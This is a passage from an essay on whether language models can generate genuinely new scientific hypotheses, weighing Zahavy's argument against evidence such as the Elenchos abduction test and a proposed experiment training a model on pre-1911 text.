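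Zahavy's argument is strongest for ideas that cannot be checked quickly. Lean can confirm a lemma in seconds or hours, but no program in 1907 could have confirmed Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Astronomers first measured the bending of starlight predicted by general relativity in 1919. A model that proposed a thousand new sets of physical assumptions would still need a way to decide which deserved years of work.

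This is a reason to expect slower progress in physics than in mathematics, but it doesn't show that language models are "structurally incapable" of new hypotheses. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes language models' ability to perform abduction as poorly understood and introduces a test for it called Elenchos. Hassabis's experiment would test Zahavy's claim more directly if the model were as capable as today's best, but there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train such a model.
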